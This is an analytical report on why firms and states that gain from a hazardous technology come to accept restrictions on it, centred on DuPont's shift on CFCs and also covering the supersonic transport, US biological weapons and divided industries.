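# When the beneficiaries of a hazardous technology accept its restriction: CFCs, the American supersonic transport, biological weapons and frontier AI

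## What it means for a beneficiary to accept a restriction

Firms and governments that gain from a dangerous technology usually resist limits on it. In this report, a beneficiary is a firm, agency or state that gains money, power or security from a technology and would lose some of that gain under a restriction. A restriction is a ban, cap, phase-out, slowdown or withdrawal of funding. Some beneficiaries have supported restrictions, and a few have asked for them. Political scientists and economists have proposed several conditions to explain these cases, including a substitute that the firm can sell, a split within the industry, payment, and fear of harsher rules. The question of why beneficiaries support restrictions now applies to frontier AI, whose leading developers publicly called for limits in September and November 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models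 at a given time and the training that produces them.

Beneficiaries' consent to a restriction needs explaining because they are hard to defeat politically. The harm from a hazard is often spread across many people who each lose a little and have little reason to organise, while the gains go to a few firms with a lot at stake. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, a study of American employers and the early welfare state, Hacker and Pierson (2002) distinguish instrumental power, which business exercises through lobbying, campaign contributions and friends in office, from structural power, which requires no lobbying because officials drop policies they fear will make firms invest less or move away. Beneficiaries also tend to employ the people who know the technology best, so they can contest the evidence of harm in detail. Finnegan and Meckling (2026) observe in *Fighting the Future* that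 business interests have often obstructed progress in climate policy.

Three American contests of this kind ended very differently. DuPont was the world's dominant producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant and aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont argued against regulation for about a decade, publicly supported international limits in 1986, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

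The supersonic transport (SST) was a faster-than-sound airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. Critics objected to its noise and feared it would harm the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, which Time's *How the SST Died* called a sharp rebuke to President Richard Nixon.

Sixteen months earlier, in November 1969, Nixon had himself renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States. The country destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

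### Acceptance, defeat and their look-alikes

A beneficiary accepts a restriction when it supports it, or stops opposing it while it could still fight. A beneficiary is defeated when the restriction takes effect although it opposed it to the end. This definition of acceptance is deliberately broad, and close to what Karapin and Vogel (2023), in *Federal Climate Policy Successes*, call business acceptance, which includes acquiescence as well as support. They study American rules on the fuel economy of cars and the efficiency of appliances. Manufacturers opposed these rules in the 1970s but later often chose to influence the details instead, partly because individual states were writing their own standards and a single national rule was easier to follow.

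The words "could still have fought" matter because firms often stop opposing a restriction once they have lost. American employers grew less hostile to the Social Security Act in the years after Congress passed it, and a historian who looked only at those years might conclude that business had wanted the law. Hacker and Pierson give several reasons to doubt this. Employers may have seen that repeal was hopeless, or softened the law as officials implemented it. Some may have changed their minds. A policy can also change which firms exist, as those it favours expand and those it hurts decline. None of this shows that employers consented when the law was passed, so acceptance has to be judged by what a beneficiary did while the outcome was still open.

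Even then, a beneficiary that accepts a restriction may not want it. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, sorts the participants in a reform by when they join it and how they behave: protagonists put the proposal on the agenda, consenters join at a later stage, and antagonists continue to oppose it. Korpi objects that scholars of the welfare state repeatedly described employers who were consenters as if they had been protagonists. Both groups count as accepting under the definition used here, but consenters, unlike protagonists, may only have preferred the restriction to the alternative they expected.

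*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) similarly distinguishes sincere from strategic support. A firm's support is sincere when the policy is the one it most favours, given how it makes its money. It is strategic when the firm backs a policy it ranks lower because it thinks its favourite has no chance. American employers' backing for workmen's compensation around 1910 looks sincere. Lawsuits over injuries were costly and unpredictable, and Hacker and Pierson cite a National Association of Manufacturers survey of 25,000 employers in which 95 per cent favoured automatic compensation. The European PVC industry's support was strategic in the 1990s, when it lobbied for a programme of self-regulation to head off stricter European rules on heavy-metal stabilisers. The distinction matters because strategic support can turn back into opposition as soon as the politics change.

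Abandoning a product that had already failed can resemble acceptance, but the owner gives up little or nothing. Failure is easy to overuse as an explanation, however. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technological restraint and AI, Matthijs Maas argues that observers tend to assume that any technology a state gave up could never have worked. His list of abandoned projects includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. States dropped some projects because of cost or doubts about feasibility, and others because of bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling. A few cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Whether giving up a technology counts as acceptance depends on how much the beneficiary believed it was giving up at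 the time, which is a matter of degree.

A promise that nobody acts on can also look like acceptance. A conditional pledge requires nothing of a firm until the condition is met, and the firm often has a large say in deciding whether it has been. In 1975 DuPont officials pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Maxwell and Briscoe report that when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, the company helped to organise a trade association to resist them. DuPont did eventually stop, but it seems right to date its acceptance from 1986, when it backed an actual limit, rather than from the pledge. Vormedal and Meckling point out that a firm can even endorse a policy precisely because it knows the policy will never pass, and so delay the alternatives.

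On these definitions DuPont accepted, though late, and while asking for a much slower phase-out than the EPA wanted.

Boeing was largely defeated. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reports that the Senate ended the SST's funding despite pressure from the administration, labour and industry. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history, puts the resulting layoffs at 7,500. The project was already in some trouble, though. Airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, but Boeing's first design, with wings that swung back in flight, had proved too heavy and complex. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that in May 1971 senators refused by 58 to 37 to revive the programme, then voted 92 to 3 for termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it. The payments softened the loss, but they came after the decision and so did not secure anyone's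 consent to it.

The US government renounced its own biological weapons over the objections of part of its military. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, so this was hardly a failed product. The state therefore accepted the restriction, while some of the people inside it were defeated. All three labels are provisional, and the last depends on whom one counts as the beneficiary.

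### A simple test

The inequality below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It treats the beneficiary as a firm that cares only about money, and compares what the firm would earn by consenting with what it can expect if it refuses. The firm accepts when

S + R + T ≥ (1 − p)B + pL

where

- S is its profit under the restriction, including profit from substitutes (other products that meet the same need and that it can sell);
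- R is its gain from rivals' losses;
- T is any side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit that it receives in return for consent;
- B is its profit if nothing changes;
- p is the chance that a restriction comes anyway;
- L is its profit under that imposed rule.

The right-hand side is the value of the firm's outside option, which is what the firm expects to happen if it does not consent, including harsher rules. The firm keeps B if the threat is not carried out and falls to L if it is.

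Suppose a firm now earns 100 and would earn 20 under an imposed rule. Under the restriction on offer it would earn 45, gain 5 from its rivals' troubles and receive a payment of 4, so consent is worth 54. If the chance of an imposed rule is 0.6, refusal is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and the firm accepts. If the chance is only 0.3, refusal is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, and the firm refuses the same offer. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of an imposed rule is (100 − 54)/(100 − 20), or 0.575. Close to that point, a modest payment or a slightly better substitute can determine whether the firm accepts.

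The firm that accepts at p = 0.6 gives up nearly half its profit and would go back to fighting if the threat receded, so its support is strategic. For its support to be sincere, S + R + T would have to exceed B, so that the firm wanted the restriction even with no threat. A firm that refuses at p = 0.3 is right to fight, but three times in ten it will still end up with 20, so a defeat does not prove that it misjudged its position.

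Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, model voluntary agreements between regulators and polluters in which the possibility of legislation induces the polluters to take part. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, adds a factor that the inequality leaves out: p is the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. A firm can therefore spend money on lowering p before it considers consent. In the example, a campaign certain to lower p from 0.6 to 0.3 would be worth up to 22 to the firm, the difference between 76 and 54. This partly explains why beneficiaries so often fight a restriction before they accept it, if they accept it at all.

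The conditions in the literature affect different terms. A ready substitute raises S, a rule that burdens competitors more than oneself raises R, and payment raises T. *The Decarbonization Bargain*, a study of climate politics, describes carmakers and energy-intensive manufacturers as open to meeting climate goals in exchange for government help in funding their conversion. Doubts about the product lower B, as when an airline doubts an aircraft or a government doubts that it needs a weapon. Fear of something worse depends on p and L together, because a beneficiary has little to fear from a harsh rule that will never pass or a mild one that certainly will. Meckling (2015) makes a related argument in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, that a firm's strategy depends on how a policy would affect it and how much regulatory pressure it perceives.

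Some conditions are harder to classify. In a divided industry the terms differ from firm to firm, so one may pass the test while its competitors fail, and if a dominant company changes sides, p probably rises for the rest. Assurance that rivals will stop too mainly protects S, because a firm that holds back alone loses business to its rivals. The least promising case is a technology that much of an economy depends on and cannot quickly replace, because B is very large, S is likely to be small, and governments may fear the disruption so much that p stays low. Karapin and Vogel found that, in the cases they studied, industry accepted restrictions only when the rules were narrow and spared it long-term costs.

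### What the test omits

The inequality has no term for conviction. The people who run a firm or a government may come to believe that a product is too dangerous to make, and may act on that belief at a loss. The inequality also omits reputation, though reputation often has a monetary value. Vormedal and Meckling cite European food retailers, which in the 1990s moved from opposing to supporting import restrictions on genetically modified food because they feared losing their customers' trust. An analyst could count such fears, or pressure from staff who threaten to leave, as a reduction in B, but adjusting the numbers after the event can make the test fit any decision. The test is useful only where there is independent evidence of what the beneficiary expected. Time is a further difficulty, since a substitute may take years to become profitable and firms differ in how long their investors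 will wait.

The most serious omission, at least for states, is disagreement within the beneficiary. The inequality is written for one decision-maker with one set of expectations. For a government, most of its terms would also have to represent security, which nobody can add up as a firm adds up profit. Officers who have built their careers on a weapon stand to lose nearly everything it gives them, while a president who weighs it against the rest of the arsenal may find that it adds little. The same restriction can therefore satisfy the inequality for the president but not for the service that runs the programme.

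## A substitute ready to sell: DuPont and CFCs

DuPont is closer than any government to the single decision-maker, motivated by money, that the inequality assumes. It is also the example people cite most often to argue that firms accept a ban once they have something else to sell. The case supports that view imperfectly, because DuPont had no substitutes ready for most uses when it backed limits in 1986. It had identified substitutes in the 1970s but then stopped working on them for about five years.

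### The 1974 hypothesis and the loss of the aerosol market

General Motors' laboratories developed CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, in the 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. DuPont sold them as Freon. Because they hardly react with anything, manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s, Maxwell and Briscoe report, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The business was growing, and DuPont's scale gave it a substantial advantage over its rivals.

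The same stability turned out to be the problem. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all of the billion or so pounds released up to then were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed in Nature that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone, and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

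DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the hypothesis and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also pledged to stop production if the harm proved real. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the pledge from an advertisement in the New York Times of 30 June 1975. Meanwhile, the company warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

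Consumer companies began dropping CFCs before scientists or Congress had finished examining them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large firms followed. Their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols the same year. Federal agencies banned CFC propellants in March 1978, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). DuPont had hoped to sell a less damaging propellant, but the market disappeared before the company could bring one out.

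American producers lost sales equal to an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European firms went on selling CFCs for sprays. This left the Americans with excess capacity. For over a decade their prices barely moved in real terms, and DuPont gave large buyers heavy discounts. By the mid-1980s DuPont therefore had much less to lose from a ban on CFCs than in 1974. It had also seen public alarm destroy a market before its chemists could supply a replacement.

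### Research that stopped when the threat receded

DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Chemists knew roughly what they needed, a molecule that boiled and condensed at temperatures similar to a CFC's but had less chlorine or none. CFC-12, the common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon that does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon that does none. Such molecules had been known since the 1930s. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified one of them, HFC-134a, as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

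At that point further regulation looked likely. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16 per cent, and the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. The pressure eased after Ronald Reagan's administration, which had little sympathy for new rules, took office in 1981 and the Academy cut its predicted loss to between 2 and 4 per cent in reports in 1982 and 1983.

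DuPont and other manufacturers ended their research on substitutes around 1981. According to Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, they stopped because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone buy them. If that date is right, the research stopped before the Academy published its lower estimates, which suggests that the change of government mattered more than the change in the science. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, attributed the decision to the market, writing that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they were more expensive.

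### Why a costlier chemical needed a ban

Heckert's point is economically sound. A refrigerator works equally well with a cheap CFC or an expensive substitute, and the damage to the ozone layer falls on everyone, whichever one the refrigerator's owner buys. A manufacturer that switched alone would pay more than its competitors for something most customers could not see. Aerosols were an exception, since pump sprays were cheap and shoppers knew which cans to avoid. For refrigerants, there was almost no market for a substitute as long as CFCs remained on sale. A ban changes this, because buyers must then choose between the substitute and no refrigerant.

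By the mid-1980s DuPont expected its substitutes to sell at five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Buyers could easily afford this because the refrigerant was a tiny part of the cost of their products. ILSR, an American non-profit group, notes that a tax of $1.37 a pound in 1990 was about twice the price of the product, so a pound of CFC cost roughly 70 cents. If a refrigerator holds one pound, a substitute at ten times the price would cost $7, adding $6.30 to an appliance that sells for hundreds of dollars.

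Users worried much more about supply and the machines they already owned. When DuPont announced its phase-out, the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* quoted a spokesman for appliance makers who saw no great difficulty as long as a replacement would be available in commercial quantities. The car industry could tolerate an orderly phase-out but feared that a quick one would cause trouble for owners of older cars. CFCs were so cheap then that mechanics let leftover gas escape when they recharged an air conditioner.

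DuPont expected to gain from the substitutes because it would face less competition. Their higher price did not by itself mean a higher profit, since they also cost more to make. CFCs had become a commodity that many firms could produce, but only a few large companies could manage the difficult chemical engineering and the hundreds of millions of dollars in new plant that each substitute needed. As an invented example, a firm that clears 5 cents a pound on 100 million pounds of CFCs makes $5 million. If a ban halves its volume but it clears 50 cents a pound on the substitute, it makes $25 million, before paying for the new plant.

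The same reasoning suggests when a firm will develop a substitute. If the research costs 100, and the substitute would earn 400 under a ban and nothing without one, the research is worth doing only when the chance of a ban is above one in four. DuPont's decisions to stop its research around 1981 and restart it in 1986 fit this pattern. The pattern complicates the substitute condition, because a company that succeeds in holding off regulation weakens its own reason to develop the product that would later make regulation bearable.

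### From the ozone hole to the phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted a loss so fast or so large, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. Meanwhile, CFC production had recovered because growing demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

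In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reran the atmospheric models with these rising volumes. Almost every scenario produced a significant loss of ozone, and DuPont's internal assessment was that production should grow no further. By then EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85 per cent cut. Steed and the head of the industry's trade association both believed that strict American rules were coming unless industry acted first.

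DuPont announced its new position on 26 September 1986 in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division. Glas maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. But he wrote that all the models predicted serious losses if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and that settling the remaining questions could take decades. DuPont therefore supported a worldwide limit. Glas added that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

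A limit on growth was a bigger concession than it looked, because DuPont and other producers saw a freeze as the start of a move to substitutes. Refrigerator and car makers in expanding markets were unlikely to plan around a chemical whose supply could not grow with them. The producers disagreed with regulators mainly about speed. The EPA and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut by 1998. DuPont supported it, partly because the alternative was a faster phase-out under American law.

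In February 1988, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused in a letter of 4 March, which *Du Pont* reproduces in part. He repeated the 1975 pledge but argued that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Five years earlier, the Academy had forecast a loss of 2 to 4 per cent, but only in the distant future. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

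DuPont's promise had no timetable at first, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, while 15 makers of foam food containers pledged to switch by the end of the year. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas later committed the company to finishing by the turn of the century. DuPont was still ahead of its regulator, the EPA, whose head did not call for a complete phase-out until September, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988).

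### How ready the substitutes were

A popular account of the Montreal Protocol holds that it succeeded because substitutes already existed. Dugoua cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty. To test the idea, Dugoua counts how many American patents and scientific articles each year mentioned 14 molecules that specialists considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The study compares them with a set of hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with similar kinds of uses but no connection with ozone.

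Patents on the substitutes were few and flat until 1987. Relative to the comparison chemicals, patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which combines the comparison chemicals to resemble the substitutes before 1987, gives smaller increases of about 135 and 180 per cent. Dugoua reads the gradual rise as evidence against a hidden breakthrough. If firms had been holding back finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, and the count would have jumped and then fallen back.

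The comparison controls for general trends in chemical research, but it cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other ozone news in the same years, including the Trends Panel and DuPont's own announcement. Dugoua finds that patents rose about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers probably did not drive the increase. Whether firms were responding to the treaty or to the other news matters little for explaining why DuPont accepted limits, since either would have made a market for substitutes more likely.

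DuPont did have a head start. It had the 1980 process patent and its unfinished work from the 1970s, and it restarted its research in 1986, before the treaty. Dialogue Earth counts more than 20 patent applications by the company immediately before and after the signing. But in March 1988 company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the main refrigeration uses were at least five years away. HFC-134a had yet to pass its safety tests, and Steed said another promising compound, a solvent for electronics, had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

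DuPont spent over $30 million on the search for substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and producers around the world pooled their toxicity testing. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later, Falkner reports, DuPont said it would begin production by the end of 1990. The earlier estimates may have been deliberately pessimistic, since a firm that wants a slow phase-out has an incentive to make replacements seem far off. Or the spending and shared testing may have sped up the work.

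In 1986, DuPont had known molecules, some manufacturing experience and good reason to think it would win the race for substitutes, which had not yet started. The main substitute it already made in large quantities was HCFC-22, but refrigerators and car air conditioners had to be redesigned to use it. Economic theory predicts that countries will sign environmental treaties only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua modifies this, arguing that compliance has to look cheap in advance, and that the research prompted by a modest treaty can then make a stricter one affordable. In 1990, governments tightened the Protocol from a 50% cut to a full phase-out by 2000.

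### Profit, science or patents

Maxwell and Briscoe see profit as DuPont's main reason for accepting regulation. They argue that regulation offered the company a way out of a mature, barely profitable business and into a better one that few rivals could enter. *Du Pont* quotes a similar comment from Glas, who said that regulation was about to abolish 70 per cent of a $3 billion market and that this left "tremendous market potential". Montague, in a newsletter item on the 1986 announcement, put DuPont's share of world CFC output at 20 to 25 per cent. If the whole market was worth $2.7 billion a year, as the Los Angeles Times reported, that share would be worth roughly $540 million to $675 million.

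DuPont always gave a different account. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, testified that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (McFarland, 2007) told Congress that the company had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" on the scientific consensus, over two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives a more independent version of the argument, based on more than 35 interviews. It credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who understood the problem in the same way and wanted to regulate it. By influencing the US government and DuPont, they changed the circumstances in which every other government and firm had to decide.

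Neither explanation fits the dates on its own. In 1980 DuPont had candidate substitutes and its CFC business was already doing badly. If higher margins on substitutes had been enough, it could have asked for a ban then, but it organised the opposition. The Academy was predicting a 16 per cent ozone loss that same year, so scientific evidence alone should also have persuaded the company to change its position. It did so in 1986, when Glas was still citing models that showed no significant change in total ozone for several decades. The new findings of the mid-1980s do seem to have influenced DuPont, but largely by making regulation likely, which turned the substitutes from a hopeless product into a valuable one.

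The events of March 1988 are the best evidence for the scientific account. The Trends Panel's report was the only major change between Heckert's letter and the announcement, and senior managers accepted Steed and McFarland's recommendation in less than a week. Other facts complicate that account. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so at least one DuPont employee presumably knew its likely findings while Heckert was telling senators that no deep cuts were needed, though nothing shows that Heckert knew. Managers also understood that the report would lead to earlier regulation. One vice-president argued that other producers would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont did not, and wanted the company to have most of the credit. An executive at ICI, a British rival, described the announcement as no great change, because everyone could see that CFCs were finished.

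The executives may still have been sincere. Abbotts (1990) recounts in *Making of the Ozone Hole* that Glas told his family about the decision, that his children called it fantastic, and that he later said it had felt good to do something important. Glas also spoke of market potential. When a decision is both decent and profitable, the people who make it may not know how much each motive mattered, and outsiders cannot tell from a case like this one. A phase-out that lost money would have been a harder test of the executives' sincerity, but DuPont never faced one.

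The third explanation is that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents had run out. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that industry supported the Protocol because it phased out chemicals "no longer protected by patents" and let companies sell more profitable ones. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence. Their denial is weak evidence by itself, but the dates support it. American patents then lasted 17 years, so those on the original compounds of about 1930 would have expired around 1950, too early to explain a decision made in 1986. Tolba's remark makes more sense as a description of the market. Anyone could make CFCs, which kept margins thin, while new processes could be patented. Read this way, his remark is part of the profit explanation.

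### What went wrong for DuPont

DuPont had expected a smaller but more lucrative market. It did get one, though smaller than it had planned and less lucrative.

Some customers decided that they did not need a substitute chemical. Electronics firms used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and this was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Without waiting for DuPont's replacement, they switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing methods that left nothing to clean. An environmental manager at one of them told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the firm preferred to move at its own pace. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many industries in other trades also dropped CFCs sooner or more cheaply than expected. DuPont had expected overall demand to fall as spray makers and some foam makers turned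 to unrelated products and recycling met much of the need for servicing old equipment, but it had not planned on losing the electronics firms so quickly.

Congress then restricted the substitutes. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which contain chlorine and so damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. Environmental groups wanted many of them banned. Bedsole warned Congress in 1990 that no other technology was ready for every use, and DuPont argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment. That year's Clean Air Act amendments nevertheless limited HCFCs and scheduled an eventual end to HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. This should not have surprised DuPont, because scientists had warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable. By 1991 DuPont had accepted controls on the most damaging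 HCFCs but still defended others, such as HCFC-123, which has less than 2 per cent of CFC-12's effect on ozone. HFCs, the next group of substitutes, were already causing concern because they warm the climate.

The tax on CFCs took money that DuPont might have expected to keep. When a government limits the supply of something people still want, its price rises, and without a tax the producers keep the increase. If a limit pushed the price of CFCs from 70 cents a pound to $2.07, a tax of $1.37 would leave buyers paying $2.07 and producers receiving 70 cents. Boroshok describes the tax as capturing revenue that would otherwise have gone to producers in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, a report for the US tax authority.

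Congress enacted the tax in 1989 and later raised it, bringing the base rate to $3.35 a pound in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995. Receipts still fell, from $757 million in 1993 to $515 million in 1995, because the quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals that firms reported as sold or used dropped from 375 million pounds to 135 million. The tax apparently did more than take the producers' windfall, which would not have reduced sales any further than the legal limits did. Hoerner credits it with cutting production well below the Protocol's limits. It also made smuggling worthwhile. ACHR News, a trade paper, reported a customs agent's view that CFCs were second only to drugs among goods smuggled through Miami.

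The tax helped DuPont in one way, because each increase narrowed the price gap between CFCs and their replacements. Over the same period, DuPont changed its position on the timetable. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it adopted 1996 as its own date, citing new evidence that ozone was thinning faster than expected (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991). Its executives also urged the EPA to move faster, and President George Bush soon set the end of 1995 as the American deadline. In a 1992 advertisement, DuPont limited its promise to the United States and other developed countries, where the substitutes had buyers.

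DuPont's support in 1986 had been largely strategic, because it preferred a slow international limit to a quick domestic one. Five years later it was asking for more regulation than the law required. The scientific findings had become more worrying in the meantime, but DuPont had also built plants to make substitutes, which had to compete with CFCs as long as CFCs stayed on sale.

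## A divided industry and a leading firm that changes sides

In 1986 DuPont called for an international limit on CFCs, but European competitors such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept resisting controls, even though both had looked into substitutes during the 1970s. CFC producers had become a divided industry, in which some firms expect to gain from a restriction and others expect to lose. This split helps a government that wants to regulate, because some of the people who know the product best will contradict the claim that nobody can do without it.

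### Why firms in one industry disagree

In *Business and Global Climate Governance*, Falkner (2009) argues that business is powerful but often fails to get its way because firms want different things. An environmental rule rarely costs every company the same. A company that sells in many countries may prefer one international standard to a dozen national ones, but a company that sells only at home has little use for it. Companies with strong research can comply more cheaply. Position in the supply chain also matters. A supermarket that backs stricter food standards wins its customers' trust, while its suppliers pay much of the cost.

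A firm that can comply with a rule more cheaply than its competitors may still lose from it. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), works out how large the advantage has to be. In the model, two firms sell an identical product and choose how much to make. A rule raises each firm's unit cost by a different amount. It also raises the price and shifts sales towards the firm with the smaller cost increase. That firm gains from the rule only if its rival's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

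Suppose, for example, that the price is 90 minus the two firms' combined output, and that production costs nothing without a rule. Each firm then sells 30 units at a price of 30 and earns 900. If a rule costs the first firm 3 a unit and its rival 12, the price rises to 35. The first firm now sells 32 units and earns 1,024, while the rival earns 529. If the rule costs them 6 and 9 instead, the price is again 35, but the first firm earns only 841, so it has reason to oppose the rule even though it loses less than its rival. Foreign competitors that escape the rule make support less likely. With two of them in the market, the first firm gains only if the rule adds more than four times as much to its domestic rival's unit cost as to its own.

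Kennard tested the idea on an American climate bill of 2009, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Listed companies were more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors were in areas that relied on coal for electricity. A rise of one standard deviation in competitors' exposure to coal power was associated with an increase of about 70 per cent over the average rate of support. A company's own location made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, and location is a rough proxy for cost, but some cases fit the idea well. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which ran mostly on hydroelectric power, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose single smelter bought power from a coal-burning utility, threatened to move to Mexico.

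Firms do not always know in advance whether a regulation will benefit them. Xcel Energy opposed a renewable-energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was much harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined a campaign for a stricter one.

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, classify regulations by who gains and who pays. In "Stiglerian" situations, named after the economist George Stigler, the regulated firms benefit and many other people each bear a small part of the cost. The firms lobby for the rule and defend it afterwards, so it tends to last. In "Olsonian" situations, named after the economist Mancur Olson, a few firms bear the costs and the public shares the benefits. Those firms fight the rule, which makes it unstable unless someone compensates them. Stiglerian rules also have a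 drawback. In an earlier paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), Oye and Maxwell accept that firms may capture a regulation and still advance the general interest, but at the expense of consumers and of companies that want to enter the market.

The same rule can belong to both types in a divided industry. Limits on CFCs offered the prospect of new markets to a few large chemical companies with the research to develop substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the limits meant mainly losses for small producers, many of them in developing countries.

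A firm's public position also depends on how likely regulation looks. According to Meckling, a firm that expects to lose from a rule opposes it when pressure for regulation is low, and hedges when pressure is high, for instance by backing a milder version. A firm that expects to gain supports the rule when pressure is high but may stay out of the debate when it is low, because supporting it then would annoy the firm's peers and probably fail.

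Some firms even oppose rules they privately want, so an industry that looks united may contain several firms that would welcome a rule. Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, interviewed 71 people about American regulation of methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. When the Obama administration proposed federal limits, a few companies favoured them, but none said so in public. Companies that broke with the common line on particular provisions faced calls from other chief executives or exclusion from trade association meetings. They put up with this because they needed the same allies on other issues.

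### American and European producers of CFCs

The CFC producers disagreed largely because their governments had treated them differently in the 1970s. DuPont and its domestic competitors lost their aerosol customers, while ICI and Atochem, whose governments had rejected an aerosol ban, kept theirs. A worldwide limit in the 1980s therefore threatened the Europeans with a loss that the Americans had already taken. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

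Joe Steed, the DuPont scientist who had helped change his company's position, tried to persuade the other producers through the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create the market for it. The suspicion was reasonable, since DuPont was asking for limits on its own product, but the patent record suggests there was no breakthrough. In 1987 the European industry reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that allowed some growth in output. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Falkner notes that the leading producers all declared their support once governments had signed it.

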